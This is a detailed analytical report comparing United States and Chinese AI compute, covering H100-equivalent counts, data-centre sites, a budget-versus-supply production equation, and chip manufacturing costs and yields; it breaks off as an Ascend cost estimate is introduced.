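# Whether the United States or China Would Lead in AI Compute: Spending, Chip Costs and Research Effort

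## What it means to lead in AI compute, and where the two countries stand

Compute is the computing power available to train and run AI systems. Training is the long calculation that produces a model, and inference is running the model to answer users' requests. Both take large numbers of specialised processors, so a developer with more of them can run more experiments, train larger models and serve more customers. The United States and China are well ahead of every other country in AI development. The United States has far more compute than China on every common measure, but its lead in figures for 2025 and 2026 ranges from about 7 to 1 to about 33 to 1, depending on the measure. Whether that lead would survive a change in either country's spending, or in what its chips cost to make, depends on how each country gets its compute.

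### What an AI chip is and who makes it

An AI chip is a package that holds several pieces of silicon. The research institute Epoch AI describes the parts in its comparison of China's Huawei with America's Nvidia. The logic die does the arithmetic. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside it hold the data and feed it to the logic die. Both sit on an interposer, usually a thin slab of silicon, and thousands of fine copper wires in it connect them. A single logic die cannot be much larger than 850 square millimetres, so designers put several side by side. Nvidia's Blackwell, for example, joins two large logic dies to eight stacks of memory. Without enough memory bandwidth, the logic dies sit idle part of the time, so a shortage of either part limits the finished product.

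No American company makes such a chip from start to finish. Nvidia designs its chips and sells most of the world's AI computing power. TSMC, in Taiwan, prints the logic dies and, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components*, also does the packaging that attaches memory to logic in high-end chips. SK Hynix and Samsung, both South Korean, are leading suppliers of the memory. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, builds the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines that print the finest circuits. Google and Amazon also design AI chips, but they rely on the same foreign factories. "American" compute therefore means compute that American companies design, buy and operate, with much of the manufacturing done in allied economies. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a layer-by-layer comparison from the research firm Rhodium Group, rates the "G7+", meaning the United States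 and its allies together, as dominant in semiconductors and cloud infrastructure, and China as ahead in energy.

China is trying to build the whole AI chip supply chain at home. Huawei designs the Ascend chips, SMIC manufactures their logic dies and CXMT makes memory. US rules have barred the sale of HBM to China since December 2024. The American and Dutch governments have blocked sales of EUV machines to China since 2019, so SMIC uses older deep ultraviolet machines. Its best process in mass production fits about 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, according to Epoch AI, compared with about 224 million for the TSMC process used for Nvidia's new Rubin chips.

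Even Huawei's chips may contain foreign-made parts. A teardown of the Ascend 910C, the company's leading product in 2025, found logic from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix.

### Counting in H100-equivalents

Counting chips is a poor way to measure compute, because a 2026 chip may do several times the work of a 2022 chip. The usual unit is therefore the H100-equivalent (H100e), which expresses every chip as a multiple of Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's public database, *AI Chip Sales*, calculates H100e by dividing the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform each second by the same figure for the H100, then multiplying by the number of chips. Eight-bit numbers are short and imprecise, but good enough for most of the arithmetic inside a modern AI model.

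Huawei's Ascend 950DT has a peak 8-bit speed of about 1,000 teraFLOP/s (trillion operations a second). Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* lists the H100's specification as 1,979 teraFLOP/s.

1,000 ÷ 1,979 ≈ 0.51 H100e per chip

TechNode (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that DeepSeek, one of China's best-known AI developers, plans to install at least 160,000 of these chips at a data centre in Inner Mongolia. That many chips would be equivalent to about 81,000 H100s. The same number of Google's TPUv7 chips, each of which performs about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, would be equivalent to about 368,000 H100s.

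The H100e measures peak arithmetic speed on paper and leaves out much of what determines real performance, most plainly memory bandwidth. Huawei sells two versions of the Ascend 950 with the same logic die and the same H100e rating, but the 950DT moves 4 terabytes of data a second and the 950PR only 1.6. The 950PR is much weaker when a model is writing an answer, because the model has to read its stored parameters repeatedly. Huawei aims it at the earlier stage, in which the model processes the user's prompt and arithmetic speed matters more. Bandwidth also changes the comparison with Nvidia. The B300, one of Nvidia's leading chips, has nearly seven times the peak arithmetic speed of the 950DT (measured in 4-bit operations) but only twice its bandwidth, so the H100e exaggerates the American advantage for work limited by memory bandwidth.

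Software, by contrast, favors the United States. Programmers have had many years to refine CUDA, Nvidia's software, whereas Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the Chinese alternatives as unstable, badly documented and full of bugs. Poor software leaves chips idle more of the time. The comparison is less clear for networking. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 connects 384 chips in a single high-speed system, against 72 in Nvidia's standard rack, and Epoch AI regards this as perhaps Huawei's most competitive area. Given these factors, Epoch AI thinks Huawei's real performance probably falls short of its H100e rating, in which case the on-paper ratio somewhat overstates China's position.

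Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, released in November 2026, may prove a better unit than the H100e because it measures memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year on the new index, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. Nearly all national comparisons still use the H100e, which covers more chips than any other unit.

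### Stock, flow, ownership and access

A country's stock of compute is the total it has at a given time, and its flow is what it adds in a year. In most industries a country can lead in stock for decades while trailing in flow, but not in AI chips, because the flow grows so quickly. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling roughly every nine months. At that pace, the chips sold in the last twelve months make up 60% of all the compute ever sold, and those sold in the last two years make up 84%. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia alone will ship 23 million H100e in 2026. The world had only about 20 million at the end of 2025, judging by Google's holding of 5 million, which Epoch AI puts at a quarter of the total. A country that raised its flow enough could therefore overtake one with a larger stock within a few years.

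Chips can also be owned in one country, located in another and used by a company from a third. Suppose a Chinese company rents Nvidia servers in Malaysia from an American cloud provider to train a model. A count by owner assigns the chips to the United States, and a count by location assigns them to Malaysia, but the model is Chinese. Such arrangements are common enough to matter, and neither count includes them in Chinese compute. Renting within one country also separates the owner from the user, though it doesn't change the national totals. OpenAI owns very little hardware, yet it was using about 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025, according to the median estimate in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The recorded holdings of all Chinese companies at that date totaled roughly 1 million H100e.

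Concentration also matters, because a large site makes it easier to train a more capable model. A country's total compute is a poor guide to how many chips one developer can use for a single model. According to Epoch AI, the size of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is faster than the growth in worldwide chip sales.

### The headline shares

Several recent estimates measure AI compute in these senses. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) covers who owns the chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives the newest estimate by location, from October 2026, based on customs records and domestic production data. Voronoi's *Ranked* charts chip sales for one quarter, and Epoch AI's directory of data centres shows the largest sites.

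| Measure | United States | China | Approximate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute owned, end of 2025 (Epoch AI) | Over 70% of the world total, counting five companies only | Just over 5% | At least 13 to 1 |
| Compute by country where it ended up, since 2022 (Epoch AI) | 72% | About 10% | 7 to 1 |
| Sales by nationality of chip designer, last quarter of 2025 (Voronoi) | 4.38 million H100e | 0.13 million H100e | 33 to 1 |
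| Largest American site and Huawei's Horinger, late 2026 (Epoch AI) | 1,475,000 H100e | 81,000 H100e | 18 to 1 |

The five companies in the first row are Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Including other American owners, such as the cloud company CoreWeave, would raise the US share, so the ratio in that row is a minimum. China's 5% covers Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips that Chinese customers bought openly. It leaves out smuggled chips, which probably explains much of the gap between China's 5% by ownership and 10% by location. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100e by the end of 2025, about a third of all the compute in China. The two counts also cover different periods. The 10% looks like the better guide to how much compute China can use at home.

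The ratio is most lopsided when sales are counted by designer, because this measures what each country's industry can supply, and China has so far relied on American designs for much of its stock. Huawei overtook Nvidia as the leading source of new compute in China, at least on paper, after official exports of Nvidia chips paused. China's share of the compute that companies own has meanwhile fallen.

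These figures are imprecise because Epoch AI works from company accounts, analysts' estimates and press reports. In most of its 90% intervals for chip sales, the top is about twice the bottom. An error of that size would turn a 7 to 1 lead into 4 to 1 or 14 to 1, but it would not change which country is ahead.

### Why gigawatts flatter China

Many data centre announcements give size in gigawatts of electrical power, and China's share of world AI compute looks much larger when measured this way. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario exercise about Europe's future in AI, puts China's current share at 11.5% in gigawatts and about 5% in H100-equivalents. The two figures describe the same chips but differ because Chinese hardware does less computation per unit of electricity.

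If Chinese-owned chips use 11.5% of the power and provide 5% of the compute, each watt they use delivers about 40% as much computing as a watt elsewhere. Individual data centres show a similar gap. Huawei's campus at Horinger gets about 480 H100e from each megawatt that reaches its computing equipment, while Colossus 2, the largest American site, gets about 1,180, or 2.5 times as much. The main cause is that SMIC cannot make transistors as small as TSMC does, and smaller transistors need less energy for each operation. China also holds many chips that Nvidia designed to stay within US export limits.

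Europe 2031 forecasts that China will have about 15% of the world's AI capacity by 2031, measured in gigawatts. If the efficiency gap stayed the same, that would be only about 7% of the computing power. Gigawatts are a sensible unit for the forecast's readers, who have to plan power grids, but they are a misleading measure of who leads in compute.

It also favors China, which generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, according to an essay in the newsletter ChinaTalk by Zilan Qian, a research scholar at the institute GovAI. Industry consumes almost two-thirds of that electricity. In Qian's account, cheap power helps China run inefficient chips, but China is limited by its supply of advanced chips and memory, and surplus electricity cannot make up for that.

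### Horinger and Colossus 2

Comparing single sites makes the gap concrete. Huawei's campus at Horinger, near Hohhot in Inner Mongolia, is among the largest data centres in China. Epoch AI estimated its capacity in November 2026 without official figures. According to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, the institute's researchers counted and measured the cooling units visible in satellite images, calculated how much heat these could remove, and inferred the electrical power from that. They estimated 286 megawatts for the four buildings with dense cooling. This falls between the two figures used as cross-checks, the 304-megawatt capacity of the campus substation and the 230-megawatt capacity of the backup generators. The researchers then used Huawei's sales to estimate which chips were inside, allowing for the delay between sale and installation.

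Three of the four buildings were running by August 2026. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts their capacity at 81,000 H100e, and according to Xataka they hold about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. Colossus 2, owned by Elon Musk's SpaceXAI in Memphis, Tennessee, had an estimated 1,112,000 H100e in the same month, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*. Horinger therefore had about 7% of Colossus 2's capacity, which is the figure Epoch AI published. The latest entry for Colossus 2 is 1,475,000 H100e, which lowers that figure to 5.5%.

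The two sites differ as much in construction speed as in size. Builders began clearing land at Horinger in October 2023 and took almost three years to reach 81,000 H100e. Colossus 2, begun in February 2025 next to an existing building, passed a million in sixteen months. Epoch AI expects a fourth building to bring Horinger to 104,000 around the end of 2026 and another to bring it to 141,000 in early 2028. Colossus 2 should reach 1,824,000 in early 2027.

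A single campus doesn't show how much compute China has in total, and the country may have larger sites that outsiders have missed. The Federal Reserve (2026), in charts that draw on Epoch AI's data, treats the figures for Chinese computing clusters as lower bounds, because coverage is thin and the authorities disclose little. Claims from inside China, by contrast, may overstate capacity. In August 2026 the energy company Envision opened a campus at Ulanqab, also in Inner Mongolia, and Global Times' *Envision, DeepSeek's Ulanqab pivot taps China's energy strengths, natl plan* (2026) presented it as the world's largest single AI computing facility. That claim rests on a planned 2 gigawatts and room for a million processors, which describe what the site could eventually hold rather than how many chips are installed.

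### From a ratio of compute to a gap in models

Chinese models are much closer to American ones in performance than the gap in computing power would suggest. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that publishes on AI risk, estimates that the United States has roughly 16 times as much computing power as China, and that the best Chinese models match the scores American models reached six and a half months earlier. Epoch AI finds that this lag has averaged seven months since 2023, ranging from four to fourteen.

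A 16-fold gap equals about three years of growth at the present pace of chip sales. Yet 80,000 Hours cites an estimate that compute alone should leave China only about 13 months behind. Better methods can account for much of that difference, because a lab today gets far more out of a given amount of compute than a lab did three years ago, and many of the methods are public. Distillation is the main suspected reason that the lag is six and a half months instead of 13. In distillation, a developer asks a stronger model millions of questions and trains its own model on the answers. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that this closes about half the gap, and 80,000 Hours likens the effect to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips.

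If a 16-fold compute disadvantage puts China 13 months behind and a fourfold gain would halve that lag, then each doubling of China's compute relative to America's shortens the lag by roughly three months. These figures may share an underlying model, so their agreement doesn't independently confirm the rule, and nobody has tested it far from present conditions. The rule does suggest why large changes in spending or chip costs might change the compute gap several-fold but the gap between models by only months.

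Some analysts see a smaller gap, or hardly any. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) concluded in the spring that the gap between the top American and Chinese models had almost closed. In the summer, Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at a record low of 6%, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*. These estimates conflict less than they seem to with a lag of six or seven months, because they compare scores, and when models improve this fast, a few points on a test can represent half a year of work.

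A lag in months is also easy to misread as a forecast. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 distinguishes the backward-looking gap, which is how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level, from the forward-looking gap, which is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current level. Published figures nearly always give the backward-looking gap. The forward-looking gap depends on how much compute and talent the follower will have in the meantime, so a country that is six months behind by the backward-looking measure and short of chips could take much longer than six months to reach the leader's current level.

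## How budgets, chip costs and research combine to produce compute

A country gets more computing power mainly by buying chips. In any one year, its budget and the output of the factories that supply it limit how many it can buy. New factories and research raise both limits, but only after some years. The effect of a bigger budget or a cheaper chip therefore depends on which limit the country has reached.

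### The production equation

For a single year, measured in H100-equivalents:

compute added = the smaller of (chip budget ÷ unit cost) and (supply limit), plus compute bought or rented abroad

The chip budget is what companies and government together spend on AI chips in the year. The supply limit is the most compute that the factories open to a country's buyers can deliver that year, whatever the price. For China, those are the domestic factories that make Huawei's and other Chinese chips. The last term covers Nvidia chips, whether legal or smuggled, and servers rented in Malaysia, and the money for them comes out of the chip budget first. For the United States, the supply limit is the part of Taiwanese and Korean output that American buyers can secure, so the last term is close to zero.

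The supply limit is the smallest of several limits. A country with enough logic dies for two million chips and enough memory for one million can make one million. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) points out that even a cheap chemical can hold up production if it has to be exceptionally pure and chipmakers need a long time to approve a new supplier. Electricity is another of these limits, because a chip is unusable without a powered building to house it. The tightest limit changes from year to year. According to *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, packaging held back chip production in 2023, power for data centres was the most common constraint on AI companies in 2024 and 2025, and chip production replaced power in 2026.

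A country's total then follows from the yearly additions:

stock = last year's stock − retirements + compute added

Rented compute counts only while the lease lasts. Retiring old chips currently reduces total compute very little. The Institute for Progress finds that older generations of AI chips have been used to train leading models for roughly four years. Sales have grown about 2.5-fold a year, and if that pace had held throughout, chips more than four years old would make up less than 3% of all compute ever sold. If chip output stopped growing, retirements would eventually offset additions. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) calculates that the world's stock would then level off at about seven times annual production, which implies that a chip lasts about seven years on average. Shortages can extend that lifetime. Meta, for example, has said it will keep some older data centres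 running longer because it cannot get new servers fast enough.

### When money buys compute and when it does not

If the budget is the smaller limit, doubling it doubles the compute added, and so does halving the unit cost. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that published the scenario *AI 2027*, made such a calculation in 2025. Public reports indicated that Chinese companies spent about a quarter as much as American companies on AI chips, and the group tentatively estimated that sanctions made compute about 60% more expensive for the Chinese companies.

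4 × 1.6 = 6.4

On those figures, the United States would add 6.4 times as much compute as China each year. The group estimated that the United States already had five times as much compute as China, and concluded that the gap would stay about the same size. The calculation is valid only if money is the limit in both countries. It also treats the extra cost of sanctions as the difference between Chinese and American costs, which is right only if Chinese companies would have paid American prices without sanctions.

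If the supply limit is the smaller one, extra money buys no additional chips that year. It raises prices, takes chips away from other buyers, or pays for factories that will open later. American companies were in roughly this position in May 2026, when CNAS published its report. TSMC's chief executive had said the previous November that demand was about three times what the company could produce on its advanced processes. TSMC had reportedly turned down requests for more capacity from Nvidia and from Broadcom, which designs chips for Google. Some memory prices had risen more than 600% in 2025. Much of this evidence comes from executives with an interest in talking up demand. Rental prices are harder to dismiss. Renting an H100 cost more than it had several years earlier, although old chips normally get cheaper as better ones arrive.

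A single company can escape a chip shortage by outbidding its rivals. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) expects the largest AI companies to sustain their growth in the near term by capturing large fractions of the available chips. A country has less room to do this, especially if its companies already buy most of the chips. If American companies buy about 70% of new chips, in line with their share of existing compute, buying the rest would increase the compute they add only about 1.4-fold. AI companies also used to get more of TSMC's capacity by outbidding smartphone makers, but on some production lines AI chips now use so much of the capacity that little remains to take.

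During a shortage, chips made for one country also reduce the supply available to the other. In March 2026, while regulatory uncertainty stalled sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China, Nvidia moved TSMC capacity from that chip to its newer Rubin chips, for which it had firm American orders. Suppose the United States adds 10 million H100e in a year and China adds 1 million. If the factories have spare capacity, selling China another million lowers the ratio from 10 to 1 to 5 to 1. If they are full, the American total also drops to 9 million, and the ratio falls to 4.5 to 1. The Institute for Progress likewise warns that exports leave American customers with fewer chips when supply cannot respond to demand.

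When chip supply is limited, a subsidy or cheap electricity lowers the cost of each H100e but doesn't increase the number of chips, and neither does a bigger budget. Market prices can also hide the limit. If buyers with $200 billion compete for 1 million H100e, the price could rise to $200,000 each. Dividing the budget by that price gives 1 million, as though money were the constraint. The unit cost in the equation must therefore be the cost when chips are not scarce. Actual prices seldom rise that far, partly because chipmakers also ration. TSMC reserves capacity for long-standing customers such as Apple, even when it earns less by doing so.

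### How long spending takes to work

Spending on chips can produce compute within a year or two if the chips are available, judging by Colossus 2, which took sixteen months to pass a million H100e. Spending on chip factories takes longer to produce compute. CNAS estimates that an advanced chip factory takes two to four years to build, and sometimes more, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives three to five years as typical.

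Chip output in 2026 therefore depends heavily on what manufacturers decided several years earlier. TSMC and the main memory makers invested less in 2023 and in 2024 than they had in 2022, even though spending on AI chips surged after the release of ChatGPT. They had reason to be careful, because a factory ordered during a boom may open during a slump, and such cycles have helped reduce the memory industry from more than 20 significant producers in the 1990s to three main ones. A government willing to take losses could build earlier than a private company would. This is one way Chinese state money might achieve more than its size suggests, if the factories can get the machines they need.

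Research is slower and less predictable, but it can increase chip output and lower the cost of each chip at the same time. If a factory raises its yield, the share of its chips that work, from 40% to 60%, it gets 50% more working chips from the same silicon wafers, and each one costs a third less. A finer manufacturing process can also increase output and lower costs, because each wafer then holds more computing power. Romeo Dean's *Compute Forecast* (2025), a supplement to *AI 2027*, projected how much faster Nvidia's Rubin chip would be than its predecessor. It attributed a 1.7-fold gain to TSMC's finer process, 1.2-fold to a larger die and 1.1-fold to everything else. On that estimate, most of the improvement would come from TSMC's manufacturing research, which China finds hardest to copy.

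*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) argues that a country or company can hardly keep a lead in AI chips without heavy investment in frontier research. More researchers should mean faster improvement, and a quality-adjusted headcount is one way to measure a country's effective research workforce. But hiring researchers does not bring immediate results. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Introduction to AI chip making in China* lists talent and know-how separately from investment because much of the knowledge needed to run a chip factory comes only with years of experience.

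In 2025 the AI Futures Project expected China to make significant numbers of fully homegrown chips in the early 2030s, or in the late 2030s if the United States tightened its controls and enforced them well. Huawei's recent lead over Nvidia in China suggests that this may happen sooner, although not all of Huawei's chips have been fully homegrown.

Automation could shorten all these delays. *The AI Industrial Explosion*, an economic growth model revised in May 2026, includes a computing sector and construction lags, and finds that the lags would not prevent very fast growth once machines had replaced human labor. That result depends on full automation, so it is weak evidence about a factory that human crews are building now.

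### A worked example

The following two countries are imaginary, and neither buys or rents compute abroad.

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Chip budget per year | $100 billion | $200 billion |
| Unit cost per H100e | $25,000 | $40,000 |
| Compute the budget could buy | 4 million H100e | 5 million H100e |
| Supply limit | 5 million H100e | 1 million H100e |
| Compute added | 4 million H100e | 1 million H100e |

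Country B has twice Country A's budget but adds only a quarter as much compute. Its factories can make only $40 billion worth of chips at the normal price, so the other $160 billion buys nothing. Neither doubling B's budget to $400 billion nor halving its unit cost would increase the compute it adds. Country A is limited by its budget instead, but it is close to its supply limit. Doubling A's budget would let it afford 8 million H100e, but its additions would rise by only 25%, to the 5 million that its suppliers can provide.

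Now suppose B spends $100 billion a year of its idle money on factories and research for five years, which doesn't reduce the compute it buys in those years. From the sixth year, its supply limit is 8 million H100e a year and its unit cost is $25,000, so the full $200 billion buys 8 million H100e a year, twice what A adds. If both countries started from nothing and retired no chips, A would have 20 million H100e after five years and B would have 5 million. B would move ahead in the ninth year, with 37 million to A's 36 million.

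The reversal happens only because A's yearly additions stay constant. If they grew by more than 15% a year, they would exceed 8 million by the sixth year and B would not lead even in new compute. Actual growth has been much faster. At 2.5-fold a year, additions would grow almost 100-fold in five years. Dean expected a slowdown after 2027, with chip output growing 1.25-fold a year. If chips also kept improving 1.35-fold a year, the historical trend in Dean's forecast, additions would still grow about 14-fold in five years. B would then need a supply limit of about 55 million H100e to match A in the sixth year.

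Huawei faces a similar problem. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* cites an estimate that the production capacity of Chinese companies like Huawei was 5.3% of Nvidia's in 2025 and would fall to 2.2% in 2027. That percentage could fall even if Chinese capacity grew a great deal, as long as Nvidia's grew faster.

### What published models include

Several published models contain parts of this equation. An older interactive forecast from Epoch AI combines investment with the amount of computing a dollar buys, so money is the only limit in the model. By contrast, *Securing Full Stack U.S. Leadership in AI*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), assumes that demand is nearly inexhaustible and focuses on what suppliers can deliver. It estimates that data centre expansion by 2030 will require 80 to 160 million H100e, at a total cost of $2 trillion.

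Europe 2031 checks its compute forecast against the limit set by the supply of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines. It assumes there will be about 700 of these machines by 2031, enough in theory to produce chips drawing 780 to 870 gigawatts from 2026 onwards. If half of that capacity went to AI, the limit would be 390 to 430 gigawatts, slightly above the forecast of 373 gigawatts. The check is of little use for China's own factories, which have to work without EUV machines.

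Dean's forecast gives the most detailed account of production:

compute produced = chip area produced × performance per unit of area

For 2025, Dean assumed an area equal to 9 million H100-sized chips, with 1.22 times the H100's performance for the same area.

9 million × 1.22 ≈ 11 million H100e

In the model, chip performance per unit of area grows 1.35-fold a year and the total chip area produced grows 1.65-fold, so compute production grows about 2.2-fold a year. Packaging and memory capacity determine how fast chip area grows. Dean expected each capacity to double every year but used a lower rate for chip area because newer chips are harder to make.

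The forecast has held up well on quantity. It put the world's stock at 18 million H100e at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's figures imply about 20 million. It was less accurate about the bottleneck. Dean thought a shortage of logic wafers was very unlikely to hold back production before 2028, but by May 2026 CNAS counted logic wafers among the tightest constraints. Someone deciding which factory to pay for needs to know which part is short, which a correct total doesn't show. The model is also of limited use for comparing countries, because it has no term for the number of researchers and sets China's share of world compute at a roughly constant 12% by judgement, without calculating what Chinese factories can make.

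Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) comes closest to combining spending, chip supply and research in one model. Investment adds compute, research makes hardware and software more efficient, and an "adjustment cost" makes rapid expansion more expensive. Users can change the returns to research and the adjustment cost. Epoch AI finds that, even with modest returns to research, the world could assemble enough effective compute (which includes gains from better software) to automate most tasks within two decades. But this result is for the global economy and does not show which country would own the chips.

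A model of national compute production would also have been useful for AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026. This scenario, also called Plan A, recommends that the United States and China slow AI development together. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the two governments would jointly control the supply of new chips, and more than a dozen supplements explain the details. The project has an economics model, which it calls "relatively scrappy" in its list of suggestions for further research, *Plan A*. None of these three accounts describes an equation that derives each country's chip output from its budget, costs and researchers, or mentions a quality-adjusted researcher count.

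The project's published estimates mostly concern how compute affects research, rather than how research affects compute. It estimates that cutting research compute tenfold would make an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, about six times slower. The project did account for the quality of researchers in its 2025 discussion of talent, but only in software. It considered a workforce a thousand times larger, made up of AI systems as productive as the best human researchers, and found that progress would speed up only 25-fold because the researchers would run short of compute for experiments.

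The production equation above is therefore original to this report, and combines inputs that these models mostly treat separately. It simplifies by switching sharply between the two limits. Factories can usually produce a little more under pressure. TSMC, for example, has pushed its 3-nanometre lines beyond their planned capacity, partly by delaying maintenance. *GATE* is more realistic here because its costs rise gradually, but using that approach in this report would require estimating how steeply costs rise in each country. The simplification matters most when a country's budget is close to what its factories' full output would cost, and much less when one limit is several times the other.

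## What a unit of computing power costs in each country

The unit cost of compute is what a buyer pays for each H100-equivalent (H100e). At the start of 2026, the chip alone cost about the same in both countries, roughly $17,700 per H100e for both Nvidia's B300 and Huawei's Ascend 910C. A memory shortage has since pushed Chinese prices up, and Huawei now quotes about four times as much per H100e for its newest chip. Manufacturing costs differ from these prices, mainly because most of what Nvidia charges is profit.

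### What an Nvidia chip costs to make

The most detailed public breakdown is Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half*. The B200 is an earlier Blackwell chip with about the same 8-bit speed as the B300.

The chip has two logic dies of about 800 square millimetres each. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC charges $17,000 for a 12-inch wafer, which has room for about 65 such dies. If 60% of them work, each good die costs about $440 and the pair about $900. The chip's 192 gigabytes of HBM memory cost around $15 a gigabyte, or $2,900, and TSMC's packaging adds $1,100. When a package fails its final test, its dies and memory are lost too, and spreading that loss over the working chips adds about $1,000 to each. This is the least certain item, with a range of $420 to $1,700, because outsiders don't know how often packages fail. The circuit board, power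 delivery, assembly and testing cost about $500 more.

An analyst at Raymond James put the B200 at about $6,000, according to Tom's Hardware, so the total looks reasonable. Memory has become more expensive since then. Epoch AI's later work, *AI Chip Components*, covers the same parts. Epoch AI's newer figure for memory's share of the cost is about two thirds, according to a DEV Community post, *Memory is two-thirds of what an AI chip costs to build*.

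None of this includes the cost of design. Nvidia's then chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company spent more than $10 billion on its modern chip designs. Spread over the about five million Blackwell chips in Epoch AI's estimate, $10 billion comes to $2,000 a chip. A company that spent as much and made 1.5 million chips, Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's output for 2026, would have to recover almost $7,000 on each. Huawei may well spend less, but a small producer pays more per chip for the same design work.

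### Nvidia's margin and what a state could save

Nvidia sells the B200 for $30,000 to $40,000, a margin of around 80% over production cost. The H100 sold for the same price at the peak of demand in 2023, when packaging was scarce, although the Raymond James analyst estimated that it cost only $3,100 to make. Production cost roughly doubled from the H100 to the B200, but the price hardly changed. The price evidently depends more on what buyers will pay than on what TSMC and the memory makers charge.

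Nvidia's accounts give a second measure. For the quarter that ended in October 2026, Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion, a gross margin of 74.8% and operating expenses of $9.2 billion. Production therefore took about a quarter of revenue; research, sales and administration took another 8%; and the remaining 67% was operating profit. The company-wide gross margin is lower than the margin on a bare chip, probably because Nvidia sells most Blackwell chips inside larger systems with lower margins. The company-wide margin is also falling. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, Nvidia has absorbed higher component costs to honor prices it had already agreed, expects a gross margin of 71% to 72% in the following quarter, and plans new prices for its next financial year.

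On the October figures, a government that paid only Nvidia's full cost, including research, would save two thirds of the price. A $40,000 B300 would cost it about $13,000, so the same budget would buy three times as many chips or, in a shortage, the same number for a third of the money. Much of an American government's saving would come at the expense of Nvidia's American shareholders. Nvidia's profits also help to secure supply. By October 2026, it had promised its suppliers $390 billion, and it may pay some of them in advance to expand faster. A government that took away the margin would have to replace that money.

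An "at cost" price also depends on whose profit it excludes. The $15 per gigabyte is a memory maker's selling price, which includes its profit. A state that controlled the memory factories, the chip foundry and the chip designer could in principle remove the profit at every stage. China is closer to that position than the United States, but there may not have been much profit to remove. TrendForce (2025), citing the Financial Times, reported in February 2025 that Huawei's Ascend production line had only just become profitable, after the yield on its latest AI chips rose from 20% to nearly 40% in a year.

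### Yield and the move to smaller dies

Yield matters because a foundry pays to process the whole wafer, including the dies that turn out not to work. The simplest formula treats defects as specks scattered at random:

Y = exp(−D·A)

Y is the share of dies without a defect, D is the number of defects per square centimetre, and A is the area of the die in square centimetres. Since the area is in the exponent, yield falls quickly as dies get larger. Huawei's 910C has two logic dies of about 6.65 square centimetres each, and the Ascend 950 that followed it has two of about 4.0. At 0.2 defects per square centimetre:

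exp(−0.2 × 6.65) ≈ 26%

exp(−0.2 × 4.0) ≈ 45%

The same wafer then gives about 1.7 times as much working silicon with the smaller die. Epoch AI thinks this is the likely reason for the change, because many of the 910C's dies reportedly came from TSMC, while the 950 depends much more on SMIC. However, each chip has less silicon to compute with.

Nobody outside SMIC knows its defect density, but the formula turns published yields into a range.

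| Source of the yield figure | Defects per cm² | 4.0 cm² die | 6.65 cm² die | 8.0 cm² die |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's central estimate for the B200's dies at TSMC | 0.06 | 77% | 65% | 60% |
| Financial Times figure for Huawei, early 2025 | 0.14 | 58% | 40% | 33% |
| Illustration used above | 0.20 | 45% | 26% | 20% |
| Epoch AI's assumed yield for a Huawei phone chip | 0.26 | 35% | 18% | 12% |

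The second row assumes that the Financial Times figure refers to dies of the 910C's size. The last row is calculated from the assumption that 70% of Huawei's phone chips work, with a die of 1.37 square centimetres. At TSMC's defect density, switching from the larger Huawei die to the smaller one would produce only about 18% more working silicon, so Nvidia has much less reason than Huawei to shrink its dies.

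The formula underestimates the number of usable dies, because a die with a defect can often still be used at lower performance. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly facing bad AI chip yields* guessed that Huawei could use many of the imperfect dies from an earlier Ascend chip this way. SMIC is also improving. The research firm SemiAnalysis uses deliberately low yields in its forecasts for SMIC and thinks the foundry will very likely beat them. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* says Chinese chip designers could get reasonable yields by joining smaller dies with advanced packaging. However, each extra piece in a package adds another chance of a fault in assembly.

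Poor yield has a surprisingly small effect on the cost of a finished chip. If only 26% of the B200's dies worked, instead of 60%, its logic would cost about $2,100 instead of $900. That would add less than a fifth to the production cost and about 3% to the selling price. But Nvidia would get fewer than half as many chips from the same wafers.

### What an Ascend costs to make

No comparable cost breakdown of an Ascend chip is public, but we can use the B200 figures to make a rough one for the 950DT, the version with fast memory. The estimate below assumes a 45% yield, the same packaging and assembly costs for Huawei as for Nvidia, and an 80% pass rate in the final test of packages. The first Ascend column also uses TSMC's wafer price and the $15 memory price.

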